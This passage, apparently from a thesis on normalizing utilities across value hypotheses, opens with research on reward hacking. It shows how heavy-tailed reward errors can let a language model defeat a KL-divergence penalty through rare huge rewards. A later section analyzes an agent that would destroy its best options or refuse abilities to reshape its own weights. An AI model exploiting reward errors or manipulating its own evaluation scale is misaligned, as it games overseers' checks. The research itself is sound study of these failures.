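Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when such errors make optimization fail. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Suppose an agent accepts only options whose estimated utility is above some threshold. If the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the expected true utility of the accepted options falls back to that of a random option, because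 a very high estimate is much more likely to come from a large error than from high true utility. If the error has a tail that falls faster than any exponential and true utility has no upper limit, the expected true utility grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Kwa and colleagues also show that a common safeguard can fail when rewards have heavy tails. The safeguard penalizes a language model for departing from its original behavior, as measured by KL divergence. But the model can produce an output with an enormous reward *t* on a fraction *c*/*t* of occasions. This raises its average reward by about *c*, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as *t* grows. Zhang and colleagues get a finite limit on the average reward for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions by replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more severely.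 *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) still lists guarantees for heavy-tailed errors as future work.

Other researchers have asked when optimizing an imperfect measure does harm rather than just failing to help. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the answer also depends on the tail of the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) says the results so far suggest that the relative thickness of the two tails is the main factor.

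The shape of the error's distribution is not enough to tell how much harm the error will do. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), large errors tend to occur where true utility is low. As the threshold rises, expected true utility falls toward its minimum, and it falls faster when the error has a thinner tail. A tenfold increase in the threshold divides expected true utility by about 100 if the tail exponent is 3, and by about 1,000 if it is 4. Gui and colleagues also find that even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N selection worse than a random pick if the errors vary most where true quality is low.

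The reward models that people have tested so far mostly look safe in this respect. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found the models' rewards consistent with light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues report that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to create heavy tails artificially for their experiments. Gui and colleagues found few failures on real answers, all of them in code generation. But all these tests rely on finite samples or searches, which can miss rare extremes.

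### Infinite variance and its remedies

Some distributions have tails so heavy that the variance is infinite. Suppose utilities start at 1 and the probability that a state's utility exceeds x is x^(−1.5). The mean is 3. Each time x doubles, states become about 2.8 times rarer, but the square of their utility quadruples, so their contribution to the variance grows by about 41% and the total has no limit.

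Dividing by an infinite standard deviation gives a force of zero, so even a hypothesis with 99% credence would have no effect on any choice with finite stakes. An agent that estimates the standard deviation from a sample would get a finite number, but with this distribution, a sample a million times as large typically gives an estimate ten times as large. Kwa and colleagues note about rewards that a distribution over a finite set of items is always bounded, so it cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but it can behave like a heavy-tailed one across all the values that matter.

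An agent can get a finite variance by capping the utility function, so that everything above the cap counts as equal to it. It can also truncate the reference distribution, which means leaving out all states above a cutoff while keeping the utility function as it is. For the distribution above, the standard deviations are:

| Cap or cutoff | Capped utility | Truncated reference distribution |
|---|---|---|
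| 100 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 19.7 | 17.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2 | 54.7 |

With either remedy, the hypothesis's influence on ordinary decisions depends on the chosen cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 100 to 10,000 reduces that influence by a factor of almost four.

Capping also limits how much harm an error can do, and Kwa and colleagues mention bounded rewards as a way to prevent the failure they describe. But capping changes the hypothesis. With a cap of 100, the agent is indifferent between a state worth 100 and one worth a million. The shape of the distribution still matters below the cap. For rewards with a maximum of 1, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) defines the tail by how densely answers cluster near the maximum.

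Truncation preserves the agent's preferences among extreme states but does not limit their normalized utilities. If the cutoff is 100, a state with utility 10,000 lies about 2,250 standard deviations above the mean. One such state, or one error of that size, can make a single hypothesis outweigh all the others.

Another remedy is to normalize by mean absolute difference, which is finite whenever the mean is because it doesn't square the differences. For the distribution above it is 3, with no cap or cutoff. It is also less sensitive to states missing from a sample. In the earlier example, the state worth 1,000 raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 10. If the ordinary utilities are normally distributed, it raises the mean absolute difference only from 1.13 to 1.33. A sample without that state would therefore overstate the hypothesis's force by about 18%, rather than by a factor of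 about 10.

But mean absolute difference also scales up rare stakes more than variance does. If a hypothesis cares only about one state with a weight of 1 in 10,000, variance normalization puts that state 100 units from the others, and mean absolute difference puts it 5,000 units away. The gap on the Bipolar hypothesis is 2 under both methods, so switching to mean absolute difference makes the rare state's gap fifty times larger relative to Bipolar's. Switching also gives up the argument from expected gains, which singles out variance.

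## Fixed references: training data, uniform weights and prior beliefs

A fixed reference distribution stays the same from one decision to the next, so the exchange rate between hypotheses does too. An agent can take the distribution from its training data, from a list of all possible states with equal weights, or from the beliefs it held before it had any evidence.

### Training data as a common anchor

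An agent that learned its value hypotheses from data already has a sample of states. It can normalize each hypothesis over that sample by evaluating it on every state and dividing by the standard deviation of the resulting values. This takes little computation and requires no guesses about what other states might be possible.

Hypotheses that remain after training also tend to agree on states in the training data, except in their units. Suppose one hypothesis values a unit of welfare at 1 and another values it at 5, and they otherwise differ only on states outside the training data. Normalizing makes them identical on every training state. The method thus matches their units on the states where they agree, and the training data determine which states those are.

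A reward function that works on the training data can fail outside it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that must reach a target while staying off grass. Its designer writes a reward function that works well on the maps they have in mind, which are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then has to cross maps with 5% lava, which the designer forgot to penalize. A robot that takes the reward function literally may drive into the lava.

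Their method treats the written reward function as evidence about the one the designer intended. The reward for a route is w·φ, where φ counts features such as grass cells and w gives the weight on each. Let φ̃ be the average counts when the robot follows the written function on the training maps. The probability that w is the intended set of weights is then proportional to

P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

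Here P(w) is the prior probability of w, β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other functions the designer could have written would have done. No training route crosses lava, so the lava count is always zero and the lava weight has no effect on the evidence. Candidates that give lava a weight of +100, −1 or −100 therefore keep their prior relative probabilities.

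A credence-weighted sum makes poor use of this uncertainty because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it amounts to planning with the average weights. If the prior treats positive and negative lava weights alike, their average is zero and the robot drives through the lava. They therefore had the robot draw a sample of candidates and choose the route with the best worst case across that sample.

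Planning for the worst case requires utility functions with comparable zero points, but maximizing a weighted sum does not. Suppose route 1 scores 5 higher than route 2 under one candidate utility function and 1 lower under another. If route 2 is set to zero under both, the worst case is −1 for route 1 and 0 for route 2, so the robot takes route 2. If route 1 is set to zero instead, the worst case is 0 for route 1 and −5 for route 2, so the robot takes route 1.

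Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried setting the zero point at the reward of the starting state, at the reward of the average feature counts from training, and at a quantity that reflects how much reward all possible routes offer. The training average worked best. They attribute this to the training and test maps being similar enough that the robot could usually find a route like those it knew, and they expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

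With this setup, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a direct indicator for each type of terrain. It did about as well when it had only raw observations and the designer had fitted the reward function to them. All the methods did much worse when the reward function relied on a classifier that could recognize only dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. A drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

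### What variance normalization would do with lava

The experiment adjusted zero points rather than spreads, so it did not test variance normalization. But the same maps show what would happen. Take a candidate that values dirt at 0.1, grass at −0.2 and lava at −100, and weight each type of terrain by how common it is:

| Reference distribution | Standard deviation | Gap between dirt and grass, in standard deviations | Distance of lava below the mean, in standard deviations |
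|---|---|---|---|
| Training maps, no lava | 0.14 | 2.2 | 727 |
| Test maps, 5% lava | 21.8 | 0.014 | 4.4 |

Normalizing over the training maps gives the candidate ordinary influence on choices about grass and overwhelming influence on choices about lava. This seems sensibly cautious because the candidate gives lava a negative value. However, a candidate that values lava at +100 would have just as much influence in the other direction, and the training data are equally consistent with both. Normalizing over the test maps limits the first candidate's influence on choices about lava, but leaves it with almost no influence on choices about grass.

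Normalizing on training data therefore favors hypotheses whose largest stakes lie outside the data. In the extreme case, a hypothesis on which only lava matters rates all training states equally good, so its standard deviation is zero. Leaving its utilities unchanged is harmless when the reference distribution covers every option, but here its utilities differ greatly once lava appears, and its influence depends on its original, arbitrary units. Ecoffet and Lehman's formula, which adds one millionth to the variance, would multiply its utilities by 1,000.

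More information from the designer can narrow the disagreement. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the agent asks the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the questions that would reveal most about the intended one. The answers also reveal preferences between suboptimal behaviors, which a single written reward function does not. The method substantially outperformed the original inverse reward design in test environments.

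### Tests of coverage distributions

The EPIC distance between reward functions provides some evidence on how much the choice of data matters. To calculate it, Gleave and colleagues first remove differences due to potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole history the added terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting state, so shaping never changes which policy is best.

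It does change the variance of the rewards. Suppose an agent reaches its goal in two steps, without discounting, and receives rewards of 0 and 1. Shaping can turn these into ½ and ½. The total is 1 either way, but the standard deviation over the two steps falls from 0.5 to 0. An agent that normalizes rewards for single steps can therefore get different scales for the same hypothesis. EPIC avoids this by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

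R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Shaping makes no difference to the result. EPIC then converts the adjusted rewards to z-scores over the coverage distribution. The distance is half the root mean square difference between the two sets of z-scores, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Gleave and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where an agent must get around a wall to a goal. They collected transitions from an agent that moved at random, from an expert, and from an agent that switched between the two. They measured how far four learned reward functions and a handmade one called Mirage were from the true reward function. The last column gives the average true reward that new agents earned after training on each function. Agents trained on the true function averaged −5.19.

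| Reward function | Distance × 1,000, random | Distance × 1,000, expert | Distance × 1,000, mixture | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Preference comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| Adversarial, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

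For the four learned functions, the distance varied by less than a factor of two across the three distributions, and their ranking stayed the same. Mirage's distance depended more on the distribution. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The expert almost never goes there, so Mirage looks identical to the true reward on the expert's data, yet an agent trained on Mirage did about as badly as one trained on the worst learned function. Of the three distributions, only the mixture included that spot often enough to reveal the difference.

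Coverage can also be too narrow for the learned functions. When the agent moved at random but was confined to a tiny square away from the goal, the distance for regression rose from 35.8 to 705, and regression fell from first to third of the four. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering a broad range of plausible transitions but leaving out impossible ones, such as teleporting, because these take weight away from plausible ones.

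Normalizing variance over the expert's data would give Mirage the same scale as the true reward and leave its stake at the false goal unlimited. Using the mixture instead would include some of that stake in the standard deviation.

### What later reward distances changed

EPIC's adjustment for shaping draws S and S′ independently, so it needs rewards for transitions that may never occur. To address this, the later paper *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* takes into account how the environment moves from state to state.

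*STARC* proved that no distance of EPIC's type is "sound". A distance is sound if, whenever two reward functions are close, optimizing one loses only a small fraction of the gap between the best and worst achievable expected reward under the other. EPIC lacks this guarantee because rewards can depend on luck. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for action *a* and −1 for action *b*, while another gives the reverse. After either action, a fair coin flip adds 100 to both rewards for heads or subtracts 100 for tails. The coin doesn't change the expected rewards, so *a* is still better under the first function and *b* under the second. But the coin causes almost all the variation in both rewards, so their correlation is 0.9998 and their EPIC distance is only 0.01.

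This does not contradict the bound Gleave and colleagues proved, because that bound also grows with the overall size of the reward function, which the coin makes about 100 times as large. Variance normalization over transitions has the same weakness that normalization over outcomes has in the farmer's case. Each function's standard deviation is about 100 rather than 1, so normalizing almost eliminates the difference between the actions. Averaging the reward over each action's possible results before normalizing avoids this, but it requires the probabilities of those results, which EPIC does not need.

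*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses samples that contain only a few of the possible transitions. It still requires distances to ignore scale, added constants and shaping. Reward distances now discard irrelevant differences better, but researchers must still choose which transitions to weight.

### Equal weights depend on the description

An agent could avoid relying on its past experience by giving every possible state the same weight. But splitting one state into two then changes the result, just as splitting an option does.

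Suppose a murderer asks which of 1,000 houses a victim is hiding in, and every state gets equal weight. If the states are "truth" and "lie", a rule against lying has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a lie scores 2 standard deviations below the truth. If each possible answer is a separate state, with 999 lies and one truth, the standard deviation falls to 0.032 and a lie scores 32 standard deviations below the truth. This gives the rule 16 times as much weight relative to any hypothesis whose standard deviation is the same under both descriptions.

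The effect can be larger when a hypothesis adds up many things. Suppose 10,000 people can each be well off or badly off, and utility is the number who are well off. An agent could give equal weight to every combination of people or to every total from 0 to 10,000:

| Items with equal weight | Standard deviation | Helping one person, in standard deviations | Helping everyone, in standard deviations |
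|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of people | 50 | 0.02 | 200 |
| Totals | 2,887 | 0.0003 | 3.5 |

In nearly all combinations, about half the people are well off, so a state in which everyone is well off counts as extremely rare. Equal weights on combinations therefore favor hypotheses that add up many separate things, especially if the agent can change them all at once. A real agent often can, for example by choosing a policy that affects a whole country.

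### The measures on MacAskill's list

MacAskill suggests several ways to give options a "size" that does not depend on how one divides them. The list was originally for the Borda rule, but the thesis assumes the same measure would work for variance voting.

One candidate, from physics, is to measure an option's size by its volume in phase space, the set of all possible positions and velocities of all particles. The total volume is finite only if someone limits the region and the speeds. A more serious difficulty is that in practically all of this volume, the particles are spread about at random and there are no people.

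Suppose states with people make up 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume of phase space and states with libraries 10⁻¹²⁰. A hypothesis that assigns a utility of 1 to states with people and 0 to all others has a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁵⁰. A similar hypothesis about libraries has a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so normalization makes its stakes count ten billion times as much. Weighting states by phase-space volume therefore gives more influence to hypotheses that value rare and intricate arrangements of matter.

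Another option is to weight worlds by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a world's shortest description in some fixed language. The weight usually halves with each additional bit, so the simplest worlds count the most, but the weights depend on the language. If translating from one language to another takes 100 bits, a world's description can be up to 100 bits longer in the second language, which would cut its weight by a factor of about 10³⁰ before any rescaling. No program can calculate the shortest description of every world, so an agent would have to approximate.

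Description length also gives surprisingly large weights to enormous worlds, because some huge numbers are easy to describe. Specifying a world with 10ᵏ identical lives only requires specifying k, which takes about 2 log₂ k bits. The weight therefore falls like 1/k², while the square of the number of lives grows as 10²ᵏ. A hypothesis that counts lives without limit then has an infinite standard deviation, so variance normalization leaves it with no influence on decisions with finite stakes.

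The principle of maximum entropy selects the distribution that is as spread out as possible while satisfying given constraints. If the only constraint is a finite list of states, it gives them equal weight, so the result still depends on how the states are described. Adding a constraint can almost determine the standard deviation by itself. If welfare can be 0, 1, 2 and so on, and its mean must be 10, the maximum-entropy distribution has a standard deviation of 10.5. If the mean must be 1,000, the standard deviation is about 1,000. The choice of mean therefore also determines how much the welfare hypothesis counts.

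The last candidate is the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would assign without any evidence. MacAskill does not choose among the four, writing that a convincing case for one would take "volumes of argumentation". The thesis relies instead on an intuitive sense of size, by which Tim picking up a cup is clearly a larger possibility than Tim picking up a whisky-filled cup at 2 a.m. on a particular day.

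Intuitive estimates of the weights may be good enough for the Borda rule, which only adds up the weights above and below each option. Variance voting multiplies weights by squared utilities, so a tiny weight on an extreme option can matter a great deal. In Sophie's case, a weight of 10⁻¹⁵ on the most extreme options was enough to determine whether she should lie, and nobody can tell by intuition whether a possibility has a weight of 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁰.

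### Prior beliefs or current ones?

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use the fundamental prior as the reference distribution in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. An agent's current beliefs also assign probabilities to the options it might face, but they change with every observation, and a scale that represents how the hypotheses really compare cannot change with them.

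One could reply that people have different priors, so the exchange rate already varies from person to person, and it is not obvious why it shouldn't also vary from one decision to the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that an agent using its current beliefs would run into problems of dynamic choice. It might have to choose one option knowing that it would then wish it had chosen another.

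A small example shows how this happens. An agent has equal credence in a welfare hypothesis and a promise-keeping hypothesis. It will learn whether its country is rich, where welfare is 40 or 60, or poor, where welfare is 49 or 51. All four levels are equally likely. Keeping and breaking a promise are also equally likely, so a promise is worth 2 standard deviations. The agent considers what to do if the country is rich and it can gain 15 units of welfare by breaking a promise:

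- Before it learns about the country, the standard deviation of welfare is 7.1. The gain is worth 2.1 standard deviations, so the agent plans to break the promise.
- Once it learns that the country is rich, the standard deviation under its current beliefs is 10. The gain is now worth 1.5 standard deviations, so the agent keeps the promise.

The agent has learned nothing about the promise or what it would gain by breaking it. Beforehand, it would even pay for a device that forced it to carry out its plan. If the prior is used as a fixed reference, the standard deviation stays at 7.1 and the agent does what it planned.

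Using the prior requires knowing what it is. The designers of an artificial agent may have written one down, but people can hardly tell what they would believe without any evidence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether the prior is just a fact about the agent's psychology or whether rationality constrains it. A prior that favors simple worlds has the same problems as description length.

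People with different priors would also normalize differently, which matters when the method combines the preferences of a group. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that any method of combining preferences already needs shared beliefs, because when people disagree about probabilities, a group's preferences cannot always be both coherent and in line with whatever its members unanimously prefer.

### The size of the universe

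A fixed prior keeps the agent's plans consistent, but it can give a hypothesis far too much or too little influence once the agent has evidence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, raised this objection about total utilitarianism and the size of the universe.

Suppose the universe has a size of 1,000,000 with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and otherwise a size of 1. On a size-proportional hypothesis such as total utilitarianism, a given level of welfare is a million times as valuable in the large universe. If welfare per unit of size is 1 in both cases, the standard deviation over the prior is

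10⁶ × √(0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 10,000.

The agent can now raise welfare by one unit per unit of size. A rival hypothesis opposes this with a stake of one standard deviation, whatever the size:

| What the agent knows | Stake on the size-proportional hypothesis | The same stake in standard deviations | Credence it needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size unknown | about 101 (expected) | 0.01 | 99% |
| Large universe | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% |
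| Small universe | 1 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

A discovery about astronomy thus determines which moral view the agent follows, even if its credences in the two views stay the same. The two views have equal variance over the prior, but an agent with this prior assigns 99.99% probability to ending up in a universe where total utilitarianism has almost no influence on its choices.

Measuring the spread over policies instead of outcomes leads to the same reversal, as in the earlier choice between promoting population growth and helping existing people. Any fixed scale preserves the million-to-one ratio between the two universes, because that ratio is part of the hypothesis.

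Some total utilitarians might accept this result. Before anyone knows the universe's size, control of the large universe is worth 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 to them in expectation, while control of the small one is worth about 1, so they should gladly trade influence in the small universe for influence in the large one. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* describes similar reasoning, on which a total utilitarian in a universe with limited resources should act as if they had made such a deal. Dai grants that a total utilitarian may not accept this. Nobody made the deal, and someone who now knows that the universe is small gains nothing by honoring it.

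Armstrong's repair is to normalize separately for each possible size. Raising welfare by one unit per unit of size then counts the same in both universes, so learning the size no longer shifts control from one hypothesis to another. But Armstrong noticed that the expected value of the rescaled utilities is no longer a rescaled version of the original expected utility.

This drawback is clearest when the agent has to act before it knows the size of the universe. Suppose option A raises welfare by one unit per unit of size only if the universe is large, and option B does so only if it is small. On total utilitarianism, A has an expected value of 100 and B about 1. After separate normalization, both improvements count the same, so only their probabilities matter, and B comes out 9,999 times as good as A. Even an agent certain of total utilitarianism would choose B, which total utilitarianism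 ranks far lower.

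## References that depend on what the agent can do

A fixed reference distribution can give weight to outcomes the agent can never bring about. The alternative is to measure spread only over reachable states, those that some policy available to the agent could bring about.

Measuring over policies prevents anyone from rigging the weights by adding impossible outcomes, such as a world where everybody lives for a million years. It also discounts outcomes that are possible but very unlikely. If a lottery ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning $1,000,000, the range over outcomes is $1,000,000, but the ticket is worth only ten cents in expectation. Armstrong made this point in the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, where a critic had complained that range normalization lets far-fetched possibilities determine behavior.

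Economists have also based weights on what is achievable. In *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, Segal (2000) gives axioms under which the best social policy maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of the most utility that person could get from society's resources.

### The weights move when abilities change

The drawback is that the exchange rate between utility functions then depends on how much there is to achieve. Suppose society's resources grow from 100 to 400 units under Segal's rule. Someone whose utility equals the resources they receive could now get a utility of 400 instead of 100, so their weight falls to a quarter of what it was. Someone whose utility is the square root of their resources could get a utility of 20 instead of 10, so their weight falls only to a half. The first person now counts half as much relative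 to the second as before, although neither person's preferences have changed.

Armstrong's 2019 post *Synthesising divergent preferences*, which prompted a debate about this, describes how an AI might combine one person's conflicting views on population ethics, such as a leaning toward total utilitarianism and a preference for equality, into a single utility function. Armstrong normalizes each candidate utility function by its range, measured from the lowest to the highest utility the person could bring about.

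A commenter asked whether "best" meant the best a human could realistically achieve or the best an unlimited optimizer could. Under total hedonic utilitarianism, an unlimited optimizer would turn the whole universe into pleasure, while a human might control one eight-billionth of it, so the optimizer's range is eight billion times larger. Under a utility function with steeply diminishing returns, it might be only 2 or 100 times larger. Switching from the realistic standard to the unlimited one would therefore cut the relative weight of total utilitarianism by a factor of between 80 million and 4 billion.

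Armstrong first answered that either standard would do, then withdrew this and chose what the person could realistically achieve. The commenter objected that the weights would then depend on how capable the person is, so an AI would learn different values from two people who differed only in ability. Armstrong replied that the range is supposed to measure how much it matters, on a given utility function, whether this person works for it or against it, and that this matters enormously when the person is about to program a powerful AI.

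The reply explains what the range measures, but not why an AI should use it to find out what someone values. If a clerk and an AI programmer have the same convictions, dividing by the range gives total utilitarianism far less weight for the programmer, whose decisions matter more on that view. This is strange if the aim is to describe their values, but makes more sense if it is to share out influence over each person's decisions, since the programmer's decisions have larger consequences to share.

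Abilities also change over time. Armstrong describes a utility function that will become either 0 or 1 within a day, after which nothing can change it by more than 10⁻¹⁰. A second utility function equals 1 if the person performs the same action every day for ten years, and 0 otherwise. Today both have a range of 1. In two days, the range of the first will shrink to almost nothing, so normalizing then would multiply its weight by billions. Armstrong considers this unavoidable for any method based on differences in future expected utility, and therefore normalizes once, at a chosen time, and keeps the result.

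The commenter replied that the person would almost certainly regret this, which suggests a flaw in the method, and that it would be better to keep options open and normalize only under pressure of time or competition. Armstrong answered that "regret" has an unusual meaning here, because the method weights preferences the person already holds. One could instead pick an idealized moment in the past, before anyone knew what they could do, but that still means choosing a time. Armstrong also considered measuring how strongly people approve of concrete examples. This would not depend on their abilities, but it would preserve their scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel about as strongly about a small number of lives as about a large one.

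### Could an agent change its own weights?

If the scale depends on the agent's abilities, the agent can change the scale by gaining or giving up abilities. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on which scale it uses to evaluate its plans.

Suppose an agent has equal credence in two hypotheses and scores each plan on the scale that will apply after the plan is carried out. It has five options, with equal weight on each:

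| Option | Utility on H1 | Utility on H2 | Score with all five options | Score if only D and E remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.40 | – |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0.40 | – |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0.65 | – |
| D | 1 | 1 | −0.60 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | −0.85 | −1 |

If the agent keeps all its options, its best option is C, which scores 0.65. If it first makes A, B and C impossible, D scores 1. The agent would therefore destroy its best options and choose D, which is worse than C on both hypotheses.

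An agent that evaluates plans on its present scale does not make this mistake. It has no reason to want different weights later, because if the scale stays the same, it will make the choices that look best on that scale now. But it may turn down useful abilities to protect its weights.

In the earlier welfare and promises example, P yields 10 more units of welfare and Q keeps one more promise. Gaining the ability to raise welfare to 30 switches the agent's choice from P to Q. Suppose the agent expects to face this choice 100 times and would use the new ability once, to gain 20 units of welfare. On the agent's present scale, leaving out the equal credences, that gain is worth 4.6 standard deviations, but each switch from P to Q loses about 0.31, or 31 in total. The agent should therefore refuse the ability even if it is free. Accepting it would reduce the weight of the welfare hypothesis and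 leave the agent with 980 fewer units of welfare.

Keeping the scale fixed, as Armstrong does by normalizing once, removes this incentive. It also prevents other people from manipulating the agent by controlling what it can do. Otherwise, anyone who wanted the agent to care more about small gains in welfare could take away its ability to make large ones.

### What counts as a random policy?

Normalizing over policies requires weighting them, and equal weights correspond to a policy chosen at random. Max-mean, the method Armstrong had favored, uses the expected utility of this random policy as its starting point. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong raises several problems with it.

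Choosing outputs at random can give a different reference distribution from choosing outcomes at random. Suppose an agent types one letter. "A" brings about one outcome, "B" brings about another, and the other 24 letters do nothing. If the three outcomes are weighted equally, a hypothesis that values only doing nothing and a hypothesis that values only A's outcome have the same gap between maximum and mean utility. If the 26 letters are weighted equally, the gap is 2/26 for the first hypothesis and 25/26 for the second. Max-mean normalization divides by this gap, so it scales up the hypothesis that favors doing nothing by 12.5 times as much as the other.

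Later choices raise a similar question. If A leads to twenty further options and B to none, B could count as one of two options or as one of twenty-one. Suppose one hypothesis values anything that follows A at 1 and B at 0, and another reverses these values. If each first step has a weight of ½, max-mean normalization treats the hypotheses alike. If each of the twenty-one endings has equal weight, the gaps between maximum and mean are 1/21 and 20/21, so the hypothesis that favors A counts twenty times as much as its rival. Variance normalization treats the two alike under either count because they are mirror images. With more complicated hypotheses, the count can change their relative weight under variance normalization too.

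Armstrong's more fundamental objection is that a random policy includes acts that no hypothesis would recommend. Being reachable does not make an option sensible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give an example in which Abdullah must choose among four grant applications. He is unsure whether all sentient creatures have moral status or only humans do:

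| Application | All sentient creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiments, since the first three applications are at least as good on both views and better on at least one. Yet receiving that application can change which one Abdullah funds. Suppose he has equal credence in the two views and gives equal weight to every application. Without the rat experiments, the standard deviations are 4.1 and 4.5, and variance voting favors eradicating the disease. Adding them changes the standard deviations to 28.4 and 4.8, and cash transfers win narrowly.

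Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest equalizing variance only over undominated options, as Gonczarowski and Segev do for range. This excludes the rat experiments. But the size of a credence does not affect which options are undominated, so even a one-in-a-million credence in a view on which random chemical tests are highly valuable would be enough to include them.

A commenter on *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* proposed another way to limit the effect of terrible acts. With ten hypotheses, the agent would draw about nine random actions, then scale each hypothesis's utility function so that the worst of them gets 0 and the best of all available actions gets 1. On average, a tenth of all actions are worse than the worst of nine random ones. Each hypothesis could therefore rule out about a tenth of the actions as disastrous, and how bad those actions are would not affect its scale.

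### The random dictator policy

Armstrong's 2019 alternative replaces the random policy with the random dictator policy, which follows the best policy of a hypothesis drawn by credence. Let πⱼ be the best policy on hypothesis *j*, and let uᵢ(πⱼ) be its expected utility on hypothesis *i*. On hypothesis *i*, the random dictator policy is worth

uᵢ(rd) = p₁uᵢ(π₁) + … + pₙuᵢ(πₙ).

The agent divides each utility function by the gap between its best policy and this value,

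ûᵢ = uᵢ / [uᵢ(πᵢ) − uᵢ(rd)],

and then maximizes p₁û₁ + … + pₙûₙ. The method therefore replaces the standard deviation with a gap, as max-mean does.

MacAskill's example with three options shows how it works. The hypotheses have 50% credence each. H1 favors A and H2 favors C, so the random dictator picks A or C with equal probability. This is worth 5 on H1 and 50 on H2, so the gaps are 10 − 5 = 5 and 100 − 50 = 50:

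| Option | Utility on H1 | Utility on H2 | H1 divided by 5 | H2 divided by 50 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The agent picks B, although the random dictator never would.

Duplicating C makes no difference, because H2's dictator can pick either copy with the same result. Under max-mean with equal weights, the duplicate would change the gaps from 3.7 and 36.7 to 5.3 and 27.5, almost halving the weight of H1 relative to H2. Acts that no hypothesis ranks first, such as the rat experiments, have no effect on the random dictator either.

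Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that ties can leave the policy undefined. A rule against lying ranks all honest acts equally, so its dictator could pick any of them, but other hypotheses may value those acts differently. Suppose A and B are honest, C is a lie, and a rival hypothesis with 50% credence values A at 0, B at 8 and C at 10. The rival's gap is 5 if the rule's dictator picks A but only 1 if it picks B, so the rival's weight differs by a factor of five.

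The gap is zero when every hypothesis's best policy is also best on hypothesis *i*. Hypothesis *i* then gets infinite weight, so the agent must choose one of the best policies for *i* and can use the other hypotheses only to break ties. Armstrong does not see this as a serious problem, because there will be many such policies to choose from. But those policies may not include a good compromise. Suppose a third hypothesis with 1% credence values A and C at 100, B at 99, and a fourth option at −10,000. Every hypothesis's best policy is A or C, so the gap is zero and the agent cannot choose B, even though B is the best compromise between the other two hypotheses and only slightly worse on the third.

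### Counting credence twice

The random dictator is more likely to follow a hypothesis with high credence, so the gap for that hypothesis is smaller and normalization scales the hypothesis up more. The weighted sum then also multiplies it by its credence. Armstrong calls this double counting and gives the example of two hypotheses with credences of 9/10 and 1/10.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, H1 and H2, with credences p₁ and p₂. Let d₁ be how much worse H2's best policy is than H1's according to H1, and define d₂ in the same way for H2. The random dictator follows H2 with probability p₂, so the gap for H1 is p₂d₁, and similarly the gap for H2 is p₁d₂. In a choice between the two best policies, the credence-weighted stakes after normalization are p₁/p₂ for H1 and p₂/p₁ for H2. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, these are 9 and 1/9, so H1 counts 81 times as much as H2 although it is only nine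 times as likely.

This makes compromise harder. In MacAskill's example, variance voting with equal weights picks B over A until the credence in H1 exceeds 90%, while random dictator normalization switches to A at 75%.

The same thing happens when similar hypotheses form a cluster. Suppose ten hypotheses have 10% credence each, and nine of them are almost identical. The random dictator nearly always does what suits those nine, so their gaps are all small. Together, the nine count about 81 times as much as the tenth.

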